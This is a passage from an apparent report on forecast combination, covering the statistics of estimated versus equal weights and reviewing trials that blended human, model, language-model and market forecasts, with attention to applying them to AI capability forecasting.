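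For two sources we can calculate the cost. Using an estimate ŵ in place of w* adds (ŵ − w*)²D to the error variance, which averages var(ŵ) × D. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, take the same term from a 2016 analysis by Claeskens and colleagues. Estimating the weight amounts to regressing the model's error on the difference between the two errors. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one question to the next, the variance of ŵ is V*/((n − 2)D), where V* is the error variance with the best weights and n is the number of outcomes. D cancels, and the expected error variance with estimated weights is

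V* × (1 + 1/(n − 2)).

With ten outcomes, the error variance is therefore 12.5% above the best achievable, whatever the correlation. The table applies this to the example, in which the crowd alone always has an error variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Crowd's best weight | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights | Variance, weights from 10 outcomes | Outcomes needed to beat equal weights |
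|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.762 | 0.790 | 0.857 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.090 | 1.122 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.977 | 1.150 | 1.099 | 8 |

The penalty for estimating weights is modest, but the possible gain is often smaller. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, credits Elliott with showing this in 2011. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weights improve on equal ones by less than 4%, so estimating them doesn't help until there are 30 outcomes. At 0.9, equal weights are so far from the best that eight outcomes are enough, though using the crowd forecast alone still beats estimating weights from ten.

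These weights are very uncertain. With ten outcomes and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate of the crowd's weight has a standard error of 0.49, when the true value is 0.92. Adding sources increases the uncertainty, because ten sources have ten error variances and 45 correlations to estimate. Soule (2019), in *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*, simulated ten correlated experts with eight past outcomes each. Equal weights reduced the error by 24% compared with an average expert, but fully estimated weights increased it by 22%.

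Yes-or-no questions are especially uninformative about weights because chance partly decides each outcome. Suppose that some events each have a true probability of 50%, and that two sources misjudge these probabilities by about 10 percentage points, independently of each other. Measured against outcomes of 0 or 1, each source's error has a variance of 0.26. Both sources share the 0.25 that comes from the events themselves, so their errors correlate at 0.96. A weight estimated from ten outcomes then has a standard error of about 1.3, which is too large to be useful when the weight should normally lie between 0 and 1. With a hundred outcomes, the standard error is still 0.36. Asking forecasters for the time horizon itself therefore reveals more about their skill than asking whether it will pass eight hours.

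All of this assumes that the sources' relative skill stays the same. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists structural breaks (lasting changes in the process being forecast) as another reason estimated weights perform badly. If a new training method makes trend lines less reliable, a longer record from before the change will only make us more confident in the wrong weights.

Estimated weights do better than equal weights when the sources differ clearly in skill, the record is long and the differences persist. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that equal weights are best exactly when each source's error variance plus its covariances with the other sources comes to the same total. For two sources, this means equal error variances. Even within a single subject, the best weighting can depend on how far ahead one is forecasting. In the paper's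 forecasts of the return of US shares over Treasury bills, which blended equal and estimated weights, the best blend was close to equal weights one month ahead, but estimated weights did better at 12 and 24 months.

### How many outcomes it takes to rank two sources

Finding out which of two sources is better sounds easier than estimating a weight. The natural test is to score both on the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of g at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide, so

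n = (2.8s/g)².

A standard deviation s of 0.15 is about what we would see if the two forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points on questions that could go either way. At that value, detecting a true gap of 0.02 takes about 440 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 70. In Baron and colleagues' tournament data, the mean forecasts of self-rated experts and of everyone else scored only 0.009 apart before extremising. With the same s, detecting that gap would take over 2,000 questions.

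AI questions that resolve together require an even larger sample. Suppose that each model release settles five questions, and that the score differences within each group of five correlate at 0.5. Each group then counts as 1.67 independent questions under the formula for effective sample size. Detecting the 0.02 gap would take about 1,300 questions, settled by more than 260 releases.

With no other information, it makes sense to favour whichever source is ahead, even if its lead is not statistically significant. But if the true gap is 0.02, the worse source will be ahead after ten independent questions about one time in three, so a lead over so few questions justifies only a small change in the weights.

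### Shrinking towards equal weights

One way to keep the change small is to estimate the weights and then move them partway back towards equality. Clemen and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version in 1986. Their prior gives every source the same error variance and every pair of sources the same correlation, which implies equal weights. As outcomes accumulate, the data have more influence and the weights can move further from equality. Soule reports that the method came close to the accuracy of a simple average, which is an improvement for estimated weights but doesn't justify abandoning equal ones.

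Diebold and Shin's version, from 2019, uses a penalty. As Su (2021), in *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees*, sets it out, the forecaster picks the weights that minimise the past squared errors plus λ times the squared distance from equal weights. If λ is zero, these are the ordinary estimated weights, and if it is very large, they are equal. For two sources, the crowd's weight works out as

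½ + k(ŵ − ½), with k = S/(S + 2λ),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the two sources' past forecasts. As S grows, k approaches 1 and the estimate counts for more.

Minimising the expected error gives the ideal value of k:

k = (w* − ½)²/[(w* − ½)² + var(ŵ)].

In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and ten outcomes, the forecaster should move 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, of the way from equal weights to the estimated weights. The expected error variance is then 1.05, lower than the 1.09 for equal weights and the 1.12 for the unadjusted estimate.

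The ideal k depends on w*, which is what we're trying to estimate. Su chooses λ by checking which value would have forecast earlier periods best, but someone with ten outcomes would have to estimate the weights on perhaps seven and choose λ on the other three. Fixing λ in advance avoids splitting the data, but the amount of shrinkage is then a matter of judgement.

Equal weights can be hard to beat, as Su's data from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters show. The data cover 21 experts' forecasts of euro-area growth over 35 quarters. The experts' errors had similar variances, and the correlations between those errors centred on 0.995. Su's method, which combines shrinkage with continual updating of the weights, performed about as well as equal weights until the COVID-19 recession, when it performed better.

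### A heuristic for correlated experts

Soule instead estimates each source's error variance separately but assumes the same correlation for every pair of sources, then calculates the best weights under that assumption. A fixed correlation of 0.3 worked best in Soule's simulations, even though the correlations between real economic forecasters were usually much higher. A low value limits how much weight the method can shift because of a few outcomes.

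A crowd and a single model have only one correlation between them, so the heuristic reduces to Bates and Granger's formula with ρ set to 0.3. In the example, it gives the crowd a weight of 0.63. If the true correlation is 0.8, the resulting weights produce an error variance of 1.04 and achieve about half of the possible improvement over equal weights. Estimating the two error sizes from ten outcomes adds roughly 0.01 to that variance. The fixed correlation also keeps both weights positive unless one source's errors are more than 3.3 times as large as the other's.

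Soule also asks when to depart from equal weights. Suppose two experts' errors are independent and one expert has half the other's error variance. The better expert's ideal weight is 0.67, so an estimated weight improves on 0.5 only if it falls between 0.5 and 0.83. Estimates based on ten outcomes range from about 0.2 to 0.9, and roughly three in four fall within that interval. Soule's resulting rule is to keep equal weights unless the measured difference in skill is large enough to conclude, at a chosen level of confidence, that the estimated weight will do better.

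In a simulation with two experts, four past outcomes and a confidence level of 90%, the rule used estimated weights for 27% of pairs. Those weights beat equal ones 86% of the time. For the remaining pairs, equal weights were the right choice only about half the time. So when the rule keeps equal weights, there is too little evidence to tell the sources apart, which is not evidence that they are equally good.

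Soule tested the heuristic on real forecasts of economic indicators from 15 countries, using 4 to 20 past quarters to estimate skill. It had a lower average error than equal weights on 57% to 71% of the series, depending on the length of the record. On individual forecasts, it was closer than equal weights only 52% to 55% of the time, so its advantage would be hard to notice in a field with ten outcomes. Soule later published the method with Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, which derives the best form of the common correlation, adds Bayesian ways to estimate it, and again reports better results than the alternatives when outcomes are few.

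The case for the heuristic is weaker with very few sources. In Soule's simulation with three experts and eight outcomes, estimating a common correlation did slightly worse than equal weights, and ignoring correlation did better than both. A hybrid of two or three sources should therefore set the correlation in advance rather than estimate it. The method also assumes that all pairs of sources are about equally correlated. Forty panellists and a trend line would violate this if the panellists' errors are more correlated with one another than with the trend line's, so it is safer to pool the panellists' forecasts first and then weight the pooled forecast against the trend line.

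Soule also compared the heuristic with a cruder method that averages only the five people with the best records. The cruder method beat the average of everyone on 54% to 63% of the economic series. On an AI panel with a handful of resolved questions, though, much of the top five's ranking would be due to luck.

### Borrowing from other domains

Forecasters can also supplement a short record with information from other sources. The model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) was built for this purpose and combines a prior probability for the event with measures of each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and of the dependence between experts. An organiser who has never scored these experts on AI could start from similar experts' records on other subjects.

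*Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) gives every forecaster a skill parameter and every question a difficulty parameter. A hard question misleads everyone, which accounts for some of the correlation between forecasters' errors. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, the model beat Bayesian models that assumed independence, which were overconfident. With ten AI questions, the values of most of its parameters would have to come from prior assumptions.

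Related tasks can share information about weights too. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022) gives each forecasting task its own weights but penalises them for departing from a shared set. Each task's weights depend only on its own record when there is no penalty, and all tasks use the same weights when the penalty is very large. On the European Central Bank's survey of growth, inflation and unemployment forecasts, an intermediate penalty usually worked best. Someone combining forecasts of AI capabilities could treat coding, mathematics and scientific research as related tasks in the same way.

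A prior can easily outweigh a short record. Suppose the crowd's best weight has averaged 0.6 in other domains, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across them, and that ten AI outcomes give an estimate of 0.92 with a standard error of 0.49. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 0.63, with 91% of the influence coming from the other domains. If we double the standard deviation to 0.30 because we think AI could differ more from those domains, the combined estimate rises to 0.69. The result depends mostly on how similar we believe AI is to domains like economics or geopolitics, and ten outcomes are too few to determine that. Proxy scores, which estimate skill without waiting for outcomes, could provide a prior based on the AI questions themselves.

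### Updating weights as outcomes arrive

Online weighting adjusts the weights every time a question resolves. In the standard rule, the organiser multiplies each source's weight by exp(−ηL), where L is the source's loss on the question and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The rule requires no estimate of correlation and never produces a negative weight.

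When the crowd gives a milestone 10% and the model gives it 60%, suppose that both start with equal weights and η is 0.5. If the milestone is reached, the Brier losses are 0.81 for the crowd and 0.16 for the model, and the crowd's weight falls to 0.42. If it isn't, the losses are 0.01 and 0.36, and the crowd's weight rises to 0.54.

At this learning rate, the pool's total Brier loss will exceed the better source's by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whatever the outcomes. That is negligible over a thousand questions, but over ten it allows an average excess of 0.14 per question, far more than the gaps we hoped to detect. The guarantee also assumes that each question resolves before the next forecast is due, which is rarely true of questions about AI.

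Kim and colleagues studied forecasting when outcomes become known late. They combined an existing forecasting model with two corrected versions of it, one with a fixed correction and one that kept learning from recent errors. They set the starting weights using a trial run on earlier data and changed them only once an outcome was known. Across 28 pairings of a data set and a model, the combination ranged from 0.15% less accurate to 11.5% more accurate than the original model.

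They also tried the method on electricity demand in seven European zones, where grid operators publish a provisional figure first and a settled one later. Combinations that learned from the provisional figures improved on the operators' own forecasts in only four zones when judged on the settled figures. Combinations that learned from the settled figures did so in all seven, even with a thirty-day delay.

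Kim and colleagues derive three conditions from the failures in their tests. The sources must change little during the delay, the record must be long enough both to set the starting weights and to benefit from them, and the outcome used for learning must be the one that counts in the end. AI forecasting has trouble meeting any of them. By the time a two-year question resolves, its organiser may have replaced the language model that answered it, so the score describes a source no longer in use. The record of resolved questions is also short. And METR has re-estimated its time horizons more than once, so the figure that settles a question today may differ from METR's figure next year.

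Another problem is that short-range questions resolve first, so for years the weights will reflect which forecasts are accurate a few months ahead. If trend lines do well over six months but badly over five years, the rule will give them the most weight when the organiser wants to use it on the longer questions.

### When one source is known to be poor

Equal weights are a good default when we can't tell the sources apart, but they can be costly when we can. From the formula for V(w), averaging two sources equally does worse than using the better one alone whenever

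r² + 2ρr > 3,

where r is the ratio of the worse source's typical error to the better one's. If the errors are independent, the worse source can have errors up to 73% larger before it harms the average. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 30%, and with 0.8 it is 11%. Equal weights are therefore less forgiving when the two sources' errors overlap.

An organiser can have good reasons besides scores for judging a source poor. A language model whose training data ended before the latest AI systems came out lacks relevant evidence, and a trend fitted to a saturated benchmark can't show further progress. Waiting for 70 resolved questions before giving such a source less weight would be a mistake. But people find such reasons more readily for forecasts they dislike, so the organiser should write down the reason and the weight before the question resolves.

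A source may also be poor because it is biased. Weights that add up to 1 can't remove a bias that both sources share, but subtracting a source's estimated average error can. This correction removes the squared bias from the expected squared error but adds sampling error of σ²/n, so it helps only if the bias is larger than σ/√n. With ten independent outcomes, that threshold is about a third of σ, the source's typical error. If a crowd consistently predicts AI progress too late by more than this, its forecasts are worth correcting, provided that the bias persists.

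Often we suspect that one source is worse without being sure. Suppose that one of the two has typical errors twice as large as the other's, with a correlation of 0.5. If we knew which, its best weight would be exactly zero. Using the better source alone gives an error variance of 1, using the worse one gives 4, and equal weights give 1.75. If we believe with probability q that the crowd is the better source, then giving it a weight of w leads to an expected error variance of

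3w² − 6qw + 1 + 3q,

which is lowest at w = q. Someone who is 75% sure of the crowd should therefore give it a weight of 0.75, for an expected variance of 1.56. Ignoring the model entirely would give 1.75, no better than equal weights.

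## What trials of human-machine hybrids found

One of the largest trials of a hybrid ran in 2019, when IARPA, a research funder within the US intelligence community, held a Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Between April and November, 1,085 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, forecast 398 questions on politics, conflict, disease, commodity prices and similar topics. The questions stayed open for 87 days on average. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) compare their system, SAGE, with a control that used human forecasts alone.

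SAGE's best official method got a Brier score of 0.3065, 10% lower than the 0.3398 of the control's best. The improvement was small relative to how much scores varied, at 0.126 standard deviations. The competition's version of the score adds up the squared errors over every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is double the score used so far, and always answering 50% gets 0.5. Each side could enter 40 official methods, so both scores are the best of many, picked once the answers were known.

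This comparison doesn't isolate what the machines contributed. SAGE's best method pooled forecasts from its own 547 participants and the control group's 538, while the control group used only its own participants' forecasts.

### Who gained from seeing a model's forecasts

Benjamin and colleagues assigned their 547 participants at random to three conditions, B, C and D. The competition's evaluation team ran the control separately, on a different platform. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average on each question, and lower is better. The last column gives the score that the best quarter reached or beat.

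| Condition | What participants saw | People | Median score | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No charts or model forecasts | 538 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| B | Charts of past data, news articles | 190 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| C | The same, plus a model's forecast | 158 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| D | The same, plus a choice of models and settings | 199 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Comparing C with B is the fairest test of the model's forecasts, because participants were assigned at random and only the forecasts differed. The median score was 0.04 better in C and the best quarter's was 0.07 better, but the mean was almost the same. Only the better forecasters in C and D scored better than the control. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. On questions with charts, the best forecasters who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control.

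Benjamin and colleagues conclude that a model's output helps skilled forecasters but not average ones. This is a fair reading, but scores were more spread out in C than in B, and a wider spread makes the best quarter look better even when the average forecaster gains nothing. Some people may have used the model well and others badly, and the results don't show whether this happened or whether only skilled people benefit.

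### Starting without a record

SAGE had to weight its sources before enough questions had resolved to show which were good, a problem known as a cold start. The rules made this harder. Models had to run automatically, without hand-tuning for individual questions, and new data sources sometimes arrived a few hours before the questions that relied on them.

Simple models worked best. At first SAGE used only ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors. It later averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight. This average was chosen from 28 candidates and clearly beat a recurrent neural network. But accuracy varied so much between questions that the ranking of the models stabilized only late in the competition.

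SAGE was similarly cautious in pooling human forecasts. It kept the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who had better records, updated often in small steps, or wrote fuller explanations. The best method let these weights grow more unequal as evidence about the forecasters accumulated. It also moved forecasts slightly towards 50% early in the season and extremised them only lightly later on. Looking back, Benjamin and colleagues found that this restraint was what distinguished it from the control's methods.

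SAGE first gave a model's forecast a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. The best method instead counted it as eight average forecasters on questions with time-series data, and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. If n people of average skill have answered a time-series question, the model's share of the total weight is 8/(8 + n), which is 50% with eight people, 17% with 40 and 5% with 150. The model's share therefore starts high and falls as more people answer, and the organiser has to guess only one number in advance.

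### Where SAGE's gain came from

Benjamin and colleagues reran the competition with parts of the system removed. The gap between SAGE and the control was 0.0333. Applying SAGE's method of pooling human forecasts to the control's own forecasts would have closed 31% of the gap. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's participants brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts at the pooling stage closed the last 3%, about 0.001.

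So most of the gain came from human forecasts and from how SAGE pooled them. The models may have contributed more than 3%, because 357 of the 547 added participants could see model forecasts on some questions. On questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, pooled forecasts from people who could see model output scored 6% better than those from people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecast to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

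The gain was small even though the best model and the pooled human forecasts did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. This can happen because errors on yes-or-no questions are usually much more correlated than scores, since both forecasts always miss in the same direction.

The models were more useful when people were scarce. Benjamin and colleagues removed participants at random to simulate a platform with too many questions for its crowd, and accuracy fell less when the pool included a model. A recommender that learned each person's skills and preferences and matched them with questions improved scores by up to 7% compared with giving everyone the questions in the same order. This was a larger gain than adding machine forecasts to the pool produced.

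Bad data caused much of the machine models' poor performance. Some sources revised their historical figures when they published new ones, and some questions had only a loosely related data series to forecast from. In these cases the models produced extreme forecasts that were occasionally excellent but more often terrible. Benjamin and colleagues would now cover fewer questions and check the data more carefully. An organiser who fits trends to AI benchmarks also has to deal with revised data whenever a benchmark's maintainers re-estimate old results.

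### Crowds and models in the pandemic

COVID-19 forecasts could be checked regularly against outcomes, and there were dozens of models to compare with people. For *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021, asking for forecasts of weekly US cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They combined forecasts from 68 members of the forecasting platform Metaculus and 323 members of Good Judgment Open with those of 46 computational models in what they called a chimeric ensemble.

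The forecasts were ranges rather than single probabilities, so the trial used the weighted interval score. It charges a forecast for the width of each range and adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside. For a range with a stated chance of 1 − α, the charge is

width + (2/α) × distance outside the range.

A 90% range from 100 to 200 receives a penalty of 100 if the outcome is inside it, and 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 if the outcome is 210. The final score is a weighted average of the penalties for several ranges and the error of the median.

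Adding people to the models improved the forecasts of cases but not of deaths. The size of the improvement on cases depended on how the researchers handled missing answers. The average human forecaster had skipped 71% of the forecasts, and the average model 34%. When the researchers used sources that had answered the current survey and filled their gaps with the median of the other forecasts, adding people lowered the score by about 8,600 on average (lower is better). The simplest method, which gave equal weights to sources that had answered everything, lowered it by about 2,800. The paper describes this smaller change as similar performance in one place and as an improvement in another. Because there were six case outcomes and several methods of filling gaps, the larger figure could largely result from choosing the best method afterwards.

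Weighting sources by past performance did not consistently improve forecasts compared with weighting them equally. For the combined ensemble, performance weights made little difference under one method of handling missing answers. Under another, they made forecasts of cases worse and forecasts of deaths better. We should expect this from so short a record, since even in the last survey, the weights for dozens of sources were based on only ten earlier outcomes.

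The human and computational ensembles also shared many errors. In all six surveys, their median forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low. A weighted average of two such forecasts lies between them, so it can be more accurate than the worse one but never the better one. Averaging still keeps an organiser who doesn't know in advance which forecast is better from relying entirely on the worse one.

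People helped with forecasts of cases but not of deaths. As a possible explanation, McAndrew and colleagues point out that deaths follow cases, and that many models use reported cases to forecast deaths. They don't know whether their human forecasters did so. They suggest asking people to forecast cases and feeding the answers into a model that forecasts deaths.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) had already tested a similar approach. It followed up the team's earlier trial in Germany and Poland, where a crowd of about six people in a typical week beat an ensemble of computational models on cases but lost to it on deaths. In the UK, 90 people took part over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. They could forecast cases and deaths directly, or adjust a model's estimate of the reproduction number (how many people each infected person goes on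 to infect) and let a simulation convert the result into cases and deaths.

The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which pools models from many research groups. A figure below 1 means the crowd did better.

| Crowd forecast | Cases, log scale | Cases, natural scale | Deaths, log scale | Deaths, natural scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
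| Direct | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Through the reproduction number | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Both together | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

Whether the crowd beat the models on cases depends on the scoring scale. Scores on the natural scale depend mostly on the weeks around the July peak, when case numbers were highest. The Hub's lower forecasts helped its score in those weeks, but the log scale penalised them more in the weeks when cases were rising. AI time horizons raise the same issue because they too have grown exponentially. If the outcome is 8 hours, forecasts of 4 and 16 hours are equally wrong on a log scale, but on the natural scale the second error is twice as large. An organiser should therefore choose the scale before the outcome is known.

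The reproduction-number method did about as well as direct forecasting on cases but very badly on deaths. Participants could preview the cases their answers implied, but Bosse and colleagues had no time to build a preview for deaths. Participants also couldn't change the simulation's fixed ratio of deaths to cases, although vaccination and the new Delta variant were probably changing the real ratio.

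These comparisons don't fully separate human forecasts from model forecasts, because the Hub's ensemble included the combined crowd forecast as one of about ten entries and participants were free to consult models. The researchers themselves also supplied 22% of the crowd's forecasts. Neither the crowd nor the models predicted the turning point. Both predicted too few cases while numbers were rising, then too many for three weeks around the peak.

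### Blending language models with markets

Prediction markets are a harder test for a hybrid. Their prices already combine the judgements of people who lose money when they are wrong, so adding a language model's forecast can improve on the price only if the model contributes something traders have missed.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents search for news and forecast independently. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction then moves the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. The researchers tested the system on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, each at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. The market price had a Brier score of 0.1106 and the system 0.1258, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. A blend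 of the two scored better than the price alone.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, got a different result. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions on the markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the outcomes were known, four language models forecast from these saved results. On the 144 questions scored, the mean of their forecasts from the last set of results scored 0.219, compared with 0.176 for the market (lower is better). A blend that gave the market half the weight scored 0.189, and one that gave it 80% scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone. Tao and colleagues took the 80% from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, in which a blend of a model and a crowd had beaten both.

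A short calculation explains how the same idea can succeed in one trial and fail in another. Let M be the market's average squared error, A the model's, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. A blend that gives the model a weight of w then scores

M + w(A − M) − w(1 − w)D.

The second term is the harm from including a worse forecaster, and the third is the benefit of averaging forecasts that differ. For small weights, the benefit exceeds the harm only if D is greater than A − M. Otherwise, no positive weight will improve on the market.

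In ForecastGym, A − M was 0.043. The scores of the two blends imply that D was about 0.034, or a typical gap of 18 percentage points between the models and the market. At the same accuracy, the models would have needed a gap of about 21 points for any blend to help. For the AIA Forecaster, A − M was only 0.015, so a typical gap of just over 12 points was enough.

In ForecastGym, the 80% blend did slightly worse than the market, but the difference is too small to show that blending hurts. The difference was 0.003, and by a rough calculation its standard error with 144 questions is also about 0.003. When Tao and colleagues scored every set of search results instead of only the last one, the two scores were closer, at 0.200 and 0.199.

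The models in ForecastGym lost mainly because traders had information that the models lacked. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the forecasts that trailed the market badly, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. On one question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. For another release, the models raised their forecasts as soon as reviews appeared online, while the market stayed below 50%, and the models were right. An organiser who could tell these cases apart beforehand would do better by varying the models' weight than by giving them the same weight on every question.

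The earlier success may be partly due to how Alur and colleagues ran their test. They used markets that had already closed and tried to keep later information out of the search results. Any leak would give the model information that traders didn't have at the time, making a blend of model and market forecasts look more accurate than it would have been. Tao and colleagues measured such leaks by repeating searches for 60 settled questions using the search services' own date filters. The outcome was almost explicit in the results for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. A language model's Brier score was 0.080 with one service's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the outcome.

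Alur and colleagues checked for leaks more carefully. They used a language model to flag leaks, checked 502 search traces by hand and estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained later information. At that rate, a system that reads 40 results would encounter at least one leak about half the time if leaks occurred at random. They also tested the system on markets that were still open, where nothing could leak, and found it highly competitive with the market in a modest sample.

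Blending can also fail when one source is much better than the rest. In a forecasting tournament on new ventures, averaging human and model forecasts did not beat the best model. But the organisers learned which model was best only from the outcomes. Someone choosing beforehand might have picked a worse model, so averaging could still have been the safer choice.

### Whether language models match superforecasters

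Alur and colleagues claim that their language-model system forecasts as well as the best people, which might seem to remove any reason to pay for a crowd. The system scored 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster answer, and 0.1099 against 0.1152 on an updated set of 602 questions.

Those who believe in parity can again object that ForecastBench compares a single language model with the median forecast of a pool of superforecasters, who here gave an average of eight answers per question. That objection doesn't apply to the AIA Forecaster, which pools the work of several agents.

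Sceptics such as Good Judgment also have good reason for doubt. The superforecasters answered before the events, whereas the AIA Forecaster answered afterwards with search tools that can leak information about the outcomes. Alur and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, but their accuracy could still differ. If the score differences vary from question to question by 0.15, the value assumed earlier for such comparisons, then a test on 498 independent questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.02 or more, and either side could be better by nearly that much. Alur and colleagues also describe ForecastBench as relatively easy, and on their harder set of questions the system trailed the market.

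ForecastGym avoids leaks, and every model it tested trailed the market. But it had no superforecasters, its models worked from a fixed set of search results, and 109 of its 150 questions were about sports and culture. Its results weaken the claim that language models have caught up with the best available forecasts, without settling how its models compare with superforecasters.

The dispute matters less for a hybrid than it seems. When two sources are equally accurate, A − M is zero, and any difference between their forecasts makes the average better than either. If the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters really do score 0.1076 and 0.1110, and their forecasts typically differ by 15 points, averaging them would give a score of 0.104. Parity would therefore strengthen the case for combining the two, as long as their forecasts continued to differ. Dropping the crowd would make sense only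 if it cost too much or the models had become clearly better.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

When people in a hybrid see the model's forecast, the result depends on how far they move towards it. Benjamin and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion. People often value advice from a person more than the same advice from a machine, and they forgive a machine's errors less readily. In one earlier experiment, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

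Condition D in the SAGE trial tested that remedy by letting people choose a model, change its settings and adjust its forecast, but they rarely did. Their average score across all questions was slightly better than condition C's, but they did not do well on the questions with charts, where the extra controls should have helped. Training looked more promising. Participants who took a half-hour course on probability, the models and when to trust them outperformed those who read popular articles about forecasting by 0.56 standard deviations. The course taught several things at once, so we can't say how much of the gain came from better use of the models.

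Trusting a model too much has a different cost. If each person moves a fraction a of the way from their own forecast to the model's, the average of the crowd moves by the same fraction, however many people there are. The crowd's individual errors still partly cancel, but the model's error doesn't. If the organiser then adds the model to the pool with a weight of v, its total weight becomes

a(1 − v) + v.

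SAGE both showed people the model's forecasts and added machine forecasts to the pool, so some double counting was likely. For example, if the crowd would have said 10%, the model says 60% and everyone moves 40% of the way towards the model, the crowd's forecast becomes 30%. Adding the model with a weight of 20% then gives 36%, which makes the model's effective weight 52% instead of the 20% the organiser intended.

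Language models also misjudge advice. Alur and colleagues tested a model on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. Without search, seeing the market price improved the model's score from 0.116 to 0.103, but the price itself scored 0.096. The model had little evidence of its own and would have done better to copy the price. With search, it had more evidence to add and beat the market whether or not it saw the price, scoring 0.075 with it and 0.085 without.

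In ForecastGym, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also moved about halfway toward market prices when Tao and colleagues let it see them. Seeing the prices improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

Alur and colleagues found that a language model that read several forecasts and chose a final probability was substantially less accurate than a simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having a supervising agent look for disagreements among the forecasts and search for facts that might resolve them.

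### What separated gains from losses

The successful hybrids combined sources that were similarly accurate and relied on different evidence. Human forecasts of COVID-19 cases were about as good as the models', and adding them helped. Forecasts of deaths depended on a relationship that models could calculate and people may have overlooked, so people had less to add. In ForecastGym, the models were so much less accurate than the market that averaging in their forecasts wasn't worthwhile.

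Hybrids also avoided the worst results more reliably than they achieved the best ones. Over 13 weeks of UK case forecasts, the combined crowd never came last among the four approaches compared, but it came first only twice. The Hub's ensemble came first four times and last at least five times. For someone who can't tell beforehand which source will do best, avoiding the worst result may matter more than occasionally having the best one.

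None of the trials found a reliable way to know in advance which source to trust on a given question. Benjamin and colleagues found no clear relationship between a question's features and whether the model or the people did better on it. Late in the competition, they trained a classifier to predict when a model would beat the pooled human forecasts. Given one question where the model did and one where it didn't, the classifier correctly distinguished them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. McAndrew and colleagues also leave open when to include people and when to use unequal weights.

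The questions in all of these trials resolved quickly. The COVID-19 forecasts looked a few weeks ahead, and ForecastGym's looked at most two weeks ahead. SAGE's questions lasted no more than eight months, and those in the AIA Forecaster's tests resolved within about a year. SAGE got past its cold start because hundreds of questions resolved in a single season. No trial ran a hybrid for several years with only a dozen outcomes, which is closer to what an organiser of AI capability forecasts would have to do.

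No trial focused on AI capabilities, where the crowd may have formed its view from the same chart that the model extends. The UK participants could consult models, and SAGE's participants could see the data behind the models, but neither trial measured how much of the participants' evidence was already in the models. No trial compared all three ways of making a hybrid on the same questions: showing people the model's forecast, combining it with their forecasts by formula, and having a person adjust the model's forecast.

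## Feedback and evidence of skill before outcomes arrive

Organisers use outcomes to decide whom to trust, and forecasters use them to learn where they went wrong. A panel forecasting AI capabilities gets too few outcomes for either purpose, and most substitutes help only with deciding whom to trust. A score based on other people's forecasts may help an organiser choose weights, but a forecaster who studies it learns what other people think, which may have little to do with what AI systems can do.

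### When experience produces skill

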